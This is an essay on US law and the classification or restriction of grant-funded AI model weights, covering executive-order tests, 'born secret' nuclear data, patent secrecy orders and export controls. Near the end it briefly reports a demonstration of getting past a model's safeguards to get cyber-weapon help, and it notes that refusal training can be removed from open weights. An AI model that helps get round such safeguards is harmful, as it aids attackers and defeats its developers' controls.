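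Sharing models saves effort, but it can make it harder to tell which data a model was trained on. If a group adapts an open materials model with sensitive data and a colleague later builds on the adapted version, someone has to know which weights came from which data. The department's cards describing each model and dataset should help. Only versions with no sensitive data in their history could sensibly be released openly.

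Working at a national laboratory does not guarantee the export exemption. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), which does unclassified science, warns its staff that the exemption does not cover all of its activities. A project loses the exemption if it agrees to let a sponsor approve its publications or to restrict its team by citizenship. The BIS rule allows a laboratory's own release review, so a Livermore scientist does not lose the exemption by sending a model through the usual internal check.

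### Who makes the determination

If a department has its own classification officials, program staff can consult them before making the award. The officials might conclude that the proposed work can be open, that all of it should be classified, or that one part should move into a separate classified project.

Classified projects usually work from a security classification guide, in which an official with original classification authority lists which elements of a subject are classified, at what level, for what reason and for how long. Other people can then mark documents correctly without making a new judgment each time. A guide for an AI project would have to be specific, for example by naming a test and a score, so that a graduate student would at least know when to stop and ask. With a description like "weights that give significant help with cyberattacks", the student would have to guess.

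NSF describes its awards as intended for "unclassified, publicly releasable research", so it generally assumes that a proposed project won't need classification. If a reviewer believes that the consortium's model will need it, NSF will probably decline the proposal or another agency will take it over.

The grant conditions include a short article for cases where the assumption turns out to be wrong. Under it, lead researchers who worry that a result may be classifiable should promptly notify their NSF program officer. NSF's *Other Post Award Requirements and Considerations* repeats this instruction but does not expressly tell them to stop work or withhold the result in the meantime. By contrast, the same chapter requires a grantee who discovers an unexpected environmental impact to stop the work causing it until NSF has had a reasonable chance to respond. In that chapter, NSF also expects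 researchers to submit significant findings for publication promptly, so the consortium's ordinary duty favors release.

If NSF still lacks original classification authority, as it did in 2002, the program officer who receives such a notice will have to get a decision from another agency. Executive Order 13526 keeps the older duty to protect the result in the meantime. Under the order, the question goes to an agency that has both classification authority and an interest in the subject, and that agency has 30 days to decide. For a model with cyberattack abilities, that agency might be the Defense Department. But this procedure applies to an existing result, and before the award there is only a proposal, so NSF would have to ask another agency for an informal opinion about a model that did not exist yet.

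NSF can stop the funding. Its conditions allow it to end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", and to suspend one without notice if that seems reasonable to protect the government's interests. The grantee can ask for a review within 30 days, but the termination stays in effect in the meantime. Losing the grant would hurt the consortium badly and might not keep the weights secret, because the universities would still have the files and the team would have less reason to cooperate.

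### Judging a model before it exists

Agencies usually can't tell from a proposal what the finished model will be able to do. If they could, they could avoid most of this trouble. Developers can estimate fairly well how a model's average prediction error will fall as they add data and computing power, but they can infer little from that average about whether the model will be able to find a flaw in a particular kind of software. Some skills improve gradually, while others seem to appear suddenly on the tests people happen to use.

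Plans also change during a project. OMAI's releases in its first months ranged from image models to coding agents, which Ai2 designed to adapt to any code repository. That skill is useful to scientists, but it is also related to finding security flaws. Reviewers who had approved "open models for science" could hardly have assessed each of these releases in advance. The Genesis program expects to take new training data every three months, so the data that will go into its later models is not yet known.

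Releasing the weights adds more uncertainty about what a model could be used to do. The Department of Energy invites other groups to adapt Genesis models to their own fields, and anyone who downloads open weights can do the same without permission. They can train the model further or connect it to tools that its makers never tried. A test of the original weights therefore gives only a minimum for what people might eventually do with them, and sometimes that minimum is far too low.

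An agency making an honest determination before the award would therefore often have to say that it does not expect to classify the results but can't rule it out. That is of limited use to a university that refuses classified work and wants a firm answer before it hires anyone.

### Thresholds and a review date

One remedy for this uncertainty is to include terms for a later classification review in the award. The funding agency and the consortium would agree on tests for a few dangerous abilities, the checkpoints at which to run them, and the score that would trigger a review. They would also name the agency that would decide on classification and set a deadline for its decision.

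The universities would know the conditions before they signed and could turn the money down. If the model crossed a threshold, officials could point to a specific event since the award, which would help them even under the narrower reading of the periodic review clause. If the model stayed below the threshold, the researchers would have good evidence that the government had considered the danger and accepted it.

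NSF already does something similar in biology. Under its grant conditions, it will add special terms in the rare cases where it funds work with enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic. These terms include a risk-reduction plan, which both NSF and the institution's review body must approve, and a requirement that the institution keep records for three years. The precedent is imperfect because biologists can often name the dangerous organism before they start, while an AI team would be setting limits on abilities that it might not find. The biology rules have also been unsettled. The government withdrew its 2024 policy and had not replaced it as of December 2025, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold, and NSF's May 2026 terms still refer to policies from 2014 and 2017.

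Someone outside the team would need to check the tests, because a team that wants to publish has little reason to look hard for a result that would prevent publication. The thresholds would also become outdated, since an ability that looked alarming at the time of the award might be common in public models eighteen months later. Keeping another model with that ability secret would then do little good, so a sensible clause would compare the model with what anyone could already download.

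The clause's wording matters even more for the export exemption. The table shows how five versions would probably fare under the BIS rule.

| What the award requires | Likely effect on the export exemption |
|---|---|
| A reminder that the government may classify the results | None; the rule expressly allows it |
| Tests at agreed checkpoints, with a report to the agency | Probably none, if the researchers remain free to publish |
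| A review that the researchers may request if they wish | The results qualify once the researchers release them in line with the review |
| A fixed waiting period while officials decide, with no veto | Doubtful; the rule excuses temporary delay for patents and does not mention this case |
| Government permission before the weights go online | The results do not qualify until the researchers have satisfied the controls and are free to publish |

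In the last case, the consortium would lose the exemption only until the restriction ended. But the restriction would last throughout training, when the foreign students need access to the checkpoints, so the work would be finished by the time the exemption returned.

A permission clause also conflicts with the directive's ban on restricting unclassified research. The agency could call the clause voluntary, but it is voluntary only in a narrow sense, because a university that refuses it will lose the grant.

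The safest version combines the first two rows of the table. The consortium would run the tests and report the results, the award would repeat that the government can classify them, and the agency would promise an answer by a date well before the planned release. If no classification order arrived by then, the consortium could publish. The weak point is the period between an alarming test result and the deadline. Requiring the consortium to wait might lose the exemption, but without that requirement a hurried team could release the weights before the agency answers. An agency can reduce that risk by scheduling the tests early and having the classifying agency agree, before the award, to review the results quickly.

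## After work has begun: the tests for classifying weights

If the consortium's award has no special terms for dangerous results, an official who becomes alarmed partway through training has to rely on the general rules of classification. NSDD-189 names classification as the means of control but gives no test for what may be classified. The tests are in *Executive Order 13526*, which Barack Obama signed in December 2009. An official has to satisfy all of them to classify the weights.

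Executive Order 13526 still governs classification in December 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, supervises the system. Its director, Michael Thomas, confirmed in August that the order defines the rules, in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). In September, Lauren Harper wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* that the system rests almost entirely on executive orders. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which can be secret as Restricted Data without passing any of the tests below.

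### An official with the power to classify

The power to classify information for the first time belongs only to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials whom the President has designated, and people to whom they have delegated it in writing. Each delegation must name an official or a position. Holders must take yearly training, including on how to avoid classifying too much, and normally lose the power if they miss the training. Someone with authority only up to Secret can't mark anything Top Secret.

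An agency without original classification authority can request it, but the request goes through ISOO and the national security adviser to the President. Involving an agency that already has the authority would usually be quicker.

Officials without this authority can still apply a decision that someone else has made, usually by following a classification guide. This derivative classification is much more common than original classification. The Knight First Amendment Institute cites 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year for which ISOO published totals. ISOO stopped publishing them because the agencies' data were so poor. If the Defense Department already had a guide that classified models above a certain score on a hacking test as Secret, a fairly junior official could apply it to a new model. The guide would not determine whether the government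 had any claim to the consortium's weights, because the order defines "information" as material with a particular connection to the government.

### Who owns and controls grant-funded weights

Information has the necessary connection to the government if the government owns it, produces it, has someone produce it on the government's behalf, or controls it. The President defined information to include both knowledge that people can communicate and documentary material in any physical form, so a file of weights easily qualifies as information. It is harder to determine whether a university's file has the necessary connection to the government.

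The consortium has the better case on ownership. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Intangible property* rule, section 200.315 of the general grant regulations, gives the recipient or subrecipient title to intangible property acquired under an award. If several universities train parts of the model under subawards, they may own different parts of it. The Defense Department's own award terms, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Intangible Property (PROP Article VI)*, carry out the same rule.

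The government has a license to use copyrighted work from an award, and may also obtain, reproduce, publish or use the award's data. It is unclear whether weights are copyrighted work, data or both, but neither label lets an agency stop the owner from publishing them. The Code of Federal Regulations requires recipients to use the property for the purpose the award authorized, but for an open science program that purpose includes publication.

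This rule may soon change. The Office of Management and Budget and 41 other agencies proposed a broad revision of the grant regulations on May 29, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reported that a stopgap funding law has blocked the revision until December 11. A university that signs an award after that date should check the ownership clause again.

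If the government doesn't own the weights, it might still control them through its right to obtain them. The closest guidance comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a dispute about diabetes drugs. A group of physicians and scientists, funded solely by about $15 million in federal grants, had followed more than 1,000 patients at 12 clinics. They reported that one drug raised the risk of death from heart disease. Other doctors doubted this and asked for the raw data, more than 55 million records, but the group refused.

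The doctors then sued the government under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public request agency records. They argued that the funding agency could inspect the data and take permanent custody of it. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them by seven votes to two. It held that data becomes an agency record only if an agency creates or obtains it, and this agency had never used its right to the data. The Court added that a grant does not generally turn private work into government work without "extensive, detailed, and virtually day-to-day supervision". The Food and Drug Administration had copied a small sample of the data during an audit, and it produced that sample when a judge in a separate proceeding ordered it to.

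If the same reasoning applied to classification, an unused right to obtain the consortium's weights would not put them under the government's control. This is an inference, because in *Forsham* the U.S. Supreme Court was interpreting FOIA, a public-records law, and not the executive order on classification. The Court stressed that FOIA deals with agency records, "not information in the abstract". The executive order does deal with information, including knowledge that nobody has written down, so an official could argue that it reaches further. But the right at issue is almost the same in both settings. It would be odd if that right were too weak to make a grantee's file a government record under FOIA but strong enough to let an agency classify the file.

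Later FOIA law partly clarifies what control means. According to FOIA Wiki's *Records Subject to FOIA*, courts usually consider four factors: whether the creator meant to keep control of the document, whether the agency can use and dispose of it as it likes, how far agency staff have read or relied on it, and how far the agency has incorporated it into its own files. These factors favor the consortium while the agency has seen only progress reports, but less so if agency staff have run a checkpoint on their own machines and used the results to make decisions.

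### The government's best arguments on control

The order provides the government's best argument. It includes instructions for grantees who produce something that seems to need classification, so its drafters must have thought that grant-funded results could be classified. It also counts a grantee's records as government records if the grant's terms put them under the funding agency's control. The periodic review clause in NSDD-189 supports the same reading.

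These provisions show that some grant-funded results can be classified, but not that all can. The definition of records refers to the terms of the particular grant. If the consortium's award requires the agency's approval before each release, the agency has a much better claim to control the weights than it would under an ordinary open grant.

An agency without that clause could try to create the connection by exercising its right to obtain the data. Once the agency held a copy of the weights, it would control that copy and could probably classify it if the other tests were met. It is much less clear whether this would bind the universities. Officials would argue that classification applies to information, so the weights would be classified wherever they were stored. The consortium could reply that this reasoning would let the government classify every copy of a chemistry textbook by buying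 one.

The consortium has the stronger argument here, since it made the weights and did not receive them from the government. It would also have good reason to make that argument, because the order allows sanctions against grantees who disclose "properly classified" information, and the weights would not be properly classified if they failed the ownership test.

If an agency takes a copy of the weights, a member of the public could request them under FOIA, because the Department of Justice reads *Forsham* as creating a strong presumption that a record in an agency's possession is an agency record. The agency could still classify the weights after receiving the request if they had not already been released under proper authority. But its head, deputy head or senior classification official would have to direct the decision or take part in it personally.

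### Contracts, cooperative agreements and laboratory computers

The order has no separate rules for different kinds of award, so any comparison of those awards is partly inferred from the order's wording and from *Forsham*.

A contract gives the government a better claim than a grant does. As the U.S. Supreme Court explained in 1980, Congress requires agencies to use a procurement contract when they mainly want to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit or use, and a grant when they want to support or stimulate a public purpose. If the Defense Department hires the consortium to build a model for its analysts, the consortium is producing the weights for the government in the ordinary sense. That would probably satisfy the order even if the contract let the universities keep the copyright.

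Justice William Brennan, who dissented in *Forsham*, thought the majority might have decided differently if the agency had bought the data under a procurement contract. He would have considered whose idea the record was, who paid for it, how closely officials supervised its creation, and how much control they kept, rather than let the form of the agreement settle the matter. An official could use similar reasoning to argue that a grant was really a purchase if the agency had specified the model in detail. Only one other justice joined Brennan's dissent, so it is a weak basis for that argument.

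A cooperative agreement is like a grant except that the agency expects to be substantially involved in the work. The recipient still normally owns the results, but that involvement can make agency control easier to show. If agency staff choose the training data, approve each stage of training and run the evaluations alongside the university team, the weights begin to look like a joint product. A monthly call and an annual site visit would fall well short of the near-daily supervision that the U.S. Supreme Court had in mind.

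Whether a model trained at a national laboratory is produced by or for the government depends largely on whose project it is. A model that the laboratory's own scientists train as part of a government program meets this test. This is probably true even where a contractor runs the laboratory and employs the staff, as is common in the Energy Department's system.

The harder case is a university team that trains its own model on a laboratory's supercomputer. The files are on a government machine, and possession matters a great deal under FOIA. But in a footnote in *Forsham*, the U.S. Supreme Court warned that physical possession is not always enough, citing its decision from the same day about Henry Kissinger's papers. According to the Department of Justice, that decision made an agency's control over a record, or lack of it, a possible deciding factor. A team that only borrows computing time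 is not obviously making its model for the Energy Department, so the agreement for using the machine could be decisive. In practice, possession might matter more than the legal argument, because the laboratory could lock the team's account while lawyers were still working on the question.

### A listed subject and damage that someone can describe

The next test is easier for the government to meet. The President listed eight categories of information that may be classified, and the broadest covers "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". Others include weapons systems, cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure. A model that is good at breaking into industrial control systems probably fits the vulnerabilities category, although its weights only help someone find flaws and don't list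 them. If an official doubted that, the weights would still fit the broader category for technology.

Even if the consortium trained the model entirely on public documents, that would not guarantee that the weights stay public. Under the order, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a new association or relationship that would itself qualify for classification. Weights are a similar case but not quite a compilation, because the order defines a compilation as a collection of existing items, and training produces new numbers.

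The damage test is more demanding. The official must determine that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. National security here means the national defense or foreign relations of the United States, including defense against transnational terrorism.

Much of the harm that people fear from AI has little to do with national defense or foreign relations. A model that made online fraud much cheaper could hurt millions of people without doing much damage to national defense. An official could more easily justify classifying a model that could disable the power supply to military bases. Models that help criminals attack hospitals or water companies fall between these cases, and the official would have to explain how the harm affects defense or foreign relations and not just public safety.

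The official doesn't have to prove that the damage would happen but does have to describe it, and "this model is dangerous" is too vague to do that. A better finding might name the equipment the model learned to attack, how often its attacks succeeded, which military units rely on that equipment, and why models already available could not do the same. The last part matters because the order's test is damage from the disclosure itself, which may be small if similar models are already public.

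Even with evidence of this kind, agencies may disagree. In the Knight First Amendment Institute article, Harper calls "damage to the national security" a vague phrase and wants Congress to have it strictly defined. In her example, the State Department clears a document for release, but the Central Intelligence Agency insists that it stay secret. Agencies could disagree in a similar way about the consortium's model if one thought it would help American defenders find flaws and another thought it would help attackers.

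### How much to classify, and for how long

Officials can classify the weights without classifying everything else in the project. The order requires them to mark which parts of a document are secret and, where practicable, to put a small secret portion in a separate addendum. It would not be sensible to sort individual weights into secret and open ones, but officials could classify the whole file and leave the research paper, most of the code and the test results open. If the code and data would let a rival retrain the model cheaply, officials might want to classify those too, but they would have to show that those materials also met the tests.

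Officials must also set a date or event that ends the classification. If they can't settle on an earlier one, it normally lasts 10 years, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. Ten years is a long time in AI, so an event would suit weights better, such as the public release of another model that passes the same hacking test. The order also requires officials to declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the standards, but someone has to check, and reviewing old secrets tends to be a low priority.

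### Doubt, basic research and forbidden reasons

An official may think damage is reasonably likely and still doubt that secrecy is necessary. In that case, the order requires officials to leave the information unclassified if there is "significant doubt" about whether it needs to be secret.

There will often be doubt about a new model. The evaluators may have tested only one checkpoint, or two teams may have got different scores because one gave the model better tools. Officials may not know whether a foreign laboratory is about to release something similar. Read literally, the rule would keep many models open. However, the official who wants to classify a model also decides whether the doubt is significant, and under the order the rule creates no rights that a court can review. The rule may still influence a careful official, but the consortium can't enforce it in court. If the doubt is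 only about the level of secrecy, the lower level applies.

The order also bars officials from classifying "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". This protection is narrower than the one in NSDD-189, which covers applied research as well as basic research. A study of how abilities develop during training might qualify, but a project to build an assistant for chemists is at least partly applied because it has a practical purpose.

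Basic research loses this protection once its connection to national security is clear. The test result that lets an official describe the damage will often also establish that connection. The protection is therefore most useful before anyone has shown a dangerous ability, when officials are relying on a prediction about what a larger checkpoint might do. The consortium could then argue that a general worry about powerful AI doesn't establish a clear connection to national security.

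Whatever the results of the other tests, officials may not classify information to hide a violation of law, inefficiency or an administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. An agency therefore may not classify the weights because it regrets funding them, or to protect a company that sells a similar model from a free competitor. Officials also may not use classification to delay the release of information that doesn't need protection, which should rule out classifying weights just to get more time to think. Motives are hard to prove, though, and an official who had one of these could probably also cite a security concern.

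### When the researchers themselves suspect a secret

If the consortium discovers the problem before any official does, the order requires it to protect the result and promptly send it to an agency that can classify it. The agency then has 30 days to decide whether to do so.

The duty depends on what the person who produced the information believes. If the team honestly thinks the model is safe, a call from a worried security agency does not trigger the duty, although the team would then find it harder to claim that nobody had considered the problem. Members of a large team may disagree, and because the text refers to the belief of "that person", one researcher who helped train the model might have the duty even if the project's leaders dismissed the worry.

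A team that accepts the duty has to protect the weights as the order would require. On a university cluster, this could mean stopping the training run, moving every recent checkpoint offline and cutting off access for most of the people who built the model. Sending the weights for review also gives the agency a copy, which could strengthen the government's claim to control them. A cautious university might first describe the test results and ask what the agency needs, though the order calls for sending the information itself.

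The order does not specify when the 30 days begin or what happens if the agency misses the deadline. The consortium could argue that the weights remain unclassified until an official decides to classify them, and that NSDD-189 protects their release until then. An official could answer that the duty to protect the weights has no stated end. This could easily matter, because agencies often miss deadlines in this system. According to ISOO, the panel that hears classification appeals has more than 1,200 cases waiting, and over half of them reached it because an agency had not answered in time. Those cases involve different deadlines, but they give little reason to expect agencies to meet this one.

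That panel, the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, could also hear a challenge from the consortium after the weights had become classified. Its members are senior officials from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, and the offices of the director of national intelligence and the national security adviser. Only the President can overturn its decisions. The order protects people who bring challenges in good faith from retaliation, but a challenger must be an authorized holder of the information and must first use the agency's own procedure. Researchers who had lost access to their own model would therefore probably lose this way of challenging the decision. The public can ask for a declassification review, but appeals from those reviews would join the same queue as appeals from classification challenges.

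### Weights that are already public

The consortium might publish the weights before officials act. The order has strict rules for making released information secret again, but its drafters were thinking of cases where the government declassifies a secret, releases it and then regrets doing so.

In that situation, the agency head must personally approve the change in writing, after the agency finds, document by document, that secrecy is necessary to prevent "significant and demonstrable damage". It must also be reasonably possible to recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. The agency must then promptly report the decision to the national security adviser and the director of ISOO. Popular open weights would fail the recovery condition, since strangers may have copied them within minutes.

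The consortium's weights were never classified, though, so the reclassification rule, read literally, does not apply to them. Officials would be classifying the weights for the first time and would have to meet only the ordinary tests. Oddly, a university's openly published model would then have fewer procedural safeguards than an old military secret that the government had chosen to release.

The consortium could argue that the stricter rule should apply by analogy, since both cases involve calling back something the public already has. An official could reply that the rule protects releases made "under proper authority", and that no official had approved this one. If the agency funded a proposal that promised to publish the weights, the universities could answer that the award gave them the authority they needed.

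The damage test would probably still prevent officials from classifying weights that are already public. An official would have to explain what further harm could come from disclosing a file that anyone can download. Under the order, a leak doesn't automatically declassify information. That rule would matter if someone posted the weights after officials had classified them, but it would help officials much less if they classified the weights only after the owner had released them.

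Partial releases are harder to judge. If the consortium has shared a checkpoint in confidence with a few trusted laboratories, the weights are not yet public, and classification could still prevent further spread. If it has published a small version of the model, officials could still classify a larger version with a dangerous ability that the small one lacks. They could also classify the weights after a paper about the training method has been published, unless the paper had already made the model easy to reproduce.

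The table applies the tests to unpublished weights from an ordinary grant, from a contract to build a model for an agency, and from a laboratory's own government program.

| Test | Grant-funded weights | Contract-funded weights | Laboratory-made weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an official with authority make the decision? | Perhaps only at another agency; NSF lacked the authority in 2002 | Depends on the agency; the Defense Department can use its own officials | Yes, through the Energy Department's classification officials |
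| Does the government own, produce or control the weights? | Doubtful, unless the award gives the agency control | Probably, because the contractor produces them for the government | Probably, but doubtful for outside users of a laboratory's computers |
| Do they concern a listed subject? | Usually, if the model has a dangerous ability relevant to defense | Same | Same |
| Can the official describe damage from disclosure? | Depends on the test results and on what other public models can do | Same, though a model built around military needs may make the damage easier to describe | Same, and sensitive training data may add a separate reason |
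| Does significant doubt rule out classification? | Yes, but the official judges the doubt | Same | Same |
| Does the bar on classifying basic research apply? | Possibly, until a link to national security becomes clear | Rarely, because the agency has ordered a model for practical use | Depends on the project; possible for open science, unlikely for weapons work |

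## Laws that can restrict research despite the directive

If the consortium's weights don't qualify for classification, officials may still be able to restrict them under another law. The directive makes an exception for restrictions set by statute, but it doesn't list the statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article that called this exception a loophole, drew attention to a memorandum that Cabinet officers received with the directive. The memorandum emphasized that agencies could still control unclassified information where Congress had expressly authorized this. It did not mention the need to keep scientific communication open or to use these powers cautiously.

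The memorandum also implied that an agency can't rely on its general duty to protect national security or its control over grant money, because Congress must have expressly given it the power to restrict research. The directive requires only that the statute be "applicable", so an official could argue that the memorandum's narrower wording has no force.

Congress had recently passed laws that fit even the narrow wording. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes additions to the Atomic Energy Act in 1980 and 1981 that let agencies control some unclassified nuclear information. The 1980 addition, for example, lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission protect the details of how companies guard their reactors and fuel, although the government usually doesn't own those details. Few AI models would contain such information. The Act's older category of secrets, Restricted Data, is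 more likely to matter.

### Nuclear secrets that nobody has to classify

Restricted Data covers the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The Department of Energy's official definition of Restricted Data excludes anything the government has declassified or removed from the category.

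Unlike information under the executive order, anything that fits this definition is secret from the moment someone produces it, and officials can only decide whether to release it. People often call it "born secret" or "born classified".

The Atomic Energy Act also applies to information the government does not own or control, as Quist explains. The consortium's best defense against classification, that the universities own the weights, would therefore fail under the Act. A private person may work out a nuclear secret but may not share it with anyone who lacks authorization. Someone without a clearance could lose the right to keep their own work.

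Someone still has to notice the information and decide whether it fits the definition of Restricted Data. Rules that the Energy Department adopted in 1998 required the secretary or deputy secretary to make that decision personally and in writing when the information was privately generated. The secretary first did so in 2001, for work on enriching uranium with lasers. It is unclear whether a university's grant-funded results would count as privately generated. If they did, a junior official could not stop the consortium's release by declaring the weights Restricted Data.

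The 1998 rules also barred officials from classifying nuclear information if they had significant doubt about the need to do so. Quist questioned whether the Act allows this rule, because Congress had already made the information secret.

### Can model weights be "born secret"?

In the essay *AI “Born Secret”?*, Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson apply this law to AI. They reason that because the source of the information doesn't matter, a model that answers a question with working instructions for a nuclear bomb may be disclosing Restricted Data, even if it assembled the answer from public sources. The government made a similar claim about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb in *United States v. Progressive* in 1979.

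According to the essay, if the public can retrieve nuclear information from open weights, those weights might have been secret from the moment training encoded the information in them. Perhaps only the weights responsible for that information would be secret, but developers usually can't isolate a fact in a few weights and delete it cleanly, so the consortium would probably have to withhold the whole file.

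The strength of the argument that secrecy laws cover a model's weights depends on how the classified information got into the model. The argument is strong if the training data accidentally included a classified weapons document and the model can recite parts of it. The weights then work much like a compressed copy of the document, and it would be strange if changing the format made the information legal to publish.

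The argument that the Atomic Energy Act restricts a model's weights is weaker if the model learned only public physics and can work out a weapon design from it. The weights then contain no design before someone asks for one. The model is more like a skilled physicist or a general simulation program, and the Act restricts data, not the ability to produce it. An official could answer that "all data concerning" weapons design is a very broad phrase, and that weights which give the same correct design to anyone who asks are as dangerous as a stored copy. That answer is reasonable if a simple question is enough to get the design, but much less persuasive if an expert has to guide the model through a hundred steps and correct its mistakes, since much of the knowledge then comes from the expert.

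The consortium would have trouble testing this itself. A model can produce a detailed bomb design that is wrong, and researchers without clearances have no reliable way to tell. An Energy Department expert could check, but the answer might be secret. The university might then learn that it can't publish the model but not which outputs caused the problem.

### Whether filters change the answer

Zhang and Henderson think that filters could affect whether a model itself is secret. A company that keeps its weights private can screen the model's answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. But anyone who downloads open weights can run the model without the filter.

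This distinction fits the Act's ban on sharing secrets better than it fits the Act's definition of a secret. If a company's weights contain a nuclear design, they contain it whether or not a filter blocks it, just as a secret paper is still secret inside a locked safe. The filter makes the company less likely to disclose the design. A filter would not help the consortium, because publishing the weights gives people everything in them.

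Training a model to refuse nuclear questions is only slightly better. The refusal is part of the weights, but users who have the weights can train it away. Removing sensitive documents before training is more useful because the model can't reproduce a document it wasn't trained on, though it might still derive a design from ordinary physics.

### How many models the Atomic Energy Act could reach

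The law does not cover the danger that worries officials in the consortium's case. A model that finds software flaws may be a serious threat, but those flaws are not nuclear data. Neither is information that helps with biological or chemical weapons. Many models can also provide facts about nuclear weapons that the government has declassified, which the law's definition excludes.

The Atomic Energy Act could still restrict models that reveal nuclear information the government has not released. These may include models trained on data from the weapons laboratories and general models with unusual skill in weapons physics, a group that could grow. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a bomb on paper from public information, and the government classified his work. Zhang and Henderson used the ability of physics students like Phillips as a rough threshold for when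 the Act might apply to models, and leading models have since passed it. However, general skill in physics doesn't prove that a model can produce a workable design, and nobody has shown that a court would treat such a model's weights as Restricted Data.

The penalties depend partly on what the researchers knew. A person commits a crime by sharing Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. The essay argues that courts might readily find such a reason if a developer had publicly warned about nuclear risks. An honest safety report could therefore become evidence against careful researchers. The attorney general can also ask a court to block a release in advance. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and give smaller developers a way to have their models checked, which would help a university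 far more than a warning after the release.

### Secrecy orders under the patent laws

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also allows the government to keep privately owned research secret, but only after someone applies for a patent. The Patent and Trademark Office shows defense agencies any applications that could affect national security. If the head of an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office must order the applicant to keep the invention secret and withhold the patent. If the government has a property interest in the invention, the agency head needs to conclude only that disclosure "might" cause harm.

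A federal grant normally gives the government a license to use inventions from the project. Whether a license counts as a property interest is debatable, but an agency would have some reason to claim the easier standard.

A secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act lasts for up to a year. The patent office can renew it for another year if the agency that requested it finds that the national interest still requires secrecy, and the Act sets no limit on the number of renewals. Orders can run longer during a war or a declared national emergency. Anyone who knowingly breaks an order risks up to two years in prison and may lose the patent rights.

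The applicant can ask the agency for compensation for the damage that secrecy causes and for any government use of the invention, and can sue if the two sides can't agree on an amount. This would offer little to an open science program. The consortium planned to give its model away, so it would have no lost sales to claim. Its losses would be scientific credit and the work that other researchers could have done with the model.

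Secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act can affect academic work. The computer scientist George Davida received one in 1978 after applying for a patent on a cipher device. But the consortium can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent. It doesn't need one to put weights online, and weights are an unlikely subject for a patent.

The risk arises when a university office that looks for inventions to license files a patent application for the consortium's new training method. A secrecy order on the method would not obviously cover the finished weights, because people can use a model without learning how it was trained. But the order would probably block the technical paper and the training code, and a cautious university might hold back the weights too.

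An agency might also be able to start the secrecy order process itself. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a university must report inventions from federally funded work to the agency that paid for them. If the university doesn't want to own an invention, the agency can take title and apply for a patent. It could then seek a secrecy order on its own application, although this would be a contrived way to stop a university from publishing a model.

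To keep a secrecy order from blocking release, the consortium could publish the weights before applying for a patent. American law gives inventors a year after publication to apply, and a secrecy order issued then could not recall the weights. By publishing first, the universities would lose their patent rights in many other countries, but that may not matter much to a consortium that wants everyone to use its results.

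### Export controls before and after publication

Export law is harder to avoid because it applies even if the researchers never file an application. Its exemption for fundamental research can cover the weights during training, and a separate exclusion for published material can cover them once anyone can download them.

The license on the weights can affect this second exclusion. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) points out that the license terms determine whether an open-weight model counts as published. The weights should count as published if the license lets people copy and share them, but may not if the consortium posts them and forbids users to share them.

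The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the same definition of "published" when it first put model weights on its export control list. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025, required a license to send model weights to most of the world if the model was closed and had been trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. BIS would normally refuse a license, except for destinations in a group of trusted countries.

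The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted open-weight models from the rule because it knew of no open model above the threshold, judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, and thought the benefits of openness outweighed the risks "for now". It also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open model, since an adversary would have no reason to steal a model when it could download a better one. BIS based the exemption for open models on those available in early 2025 and said it would keep watching for new risks from them, so the exemption could change.

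Under that rule, a model was closed until someone published its weights, so the consortium's plan to release its model later would not have made the model open-weight. During training, the consortium would have needed either the exemption for fundamental research or a model below the threshold.

The rule never took full effect. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, BIS is not currently using the rule to control weights. But officials can act without a general rule, as they did in June 2026.

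### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

In a letter on June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, that it needed a license to export its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or to give any foreign person access to them. The requirement covered foreign users inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its customers by nationality, so within hours it turned off both models for everyone.

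Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it needs a license for a particular activity. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. The letters take effect at once, without the public comment period that often precedes a new regulation.

The government was worried about cyberattacks. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that, according to officials, a trusted company had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and get help with a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and revealed only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find.

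On June 26, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. Both models were available again on July 1.

Lutnick had cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation also lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

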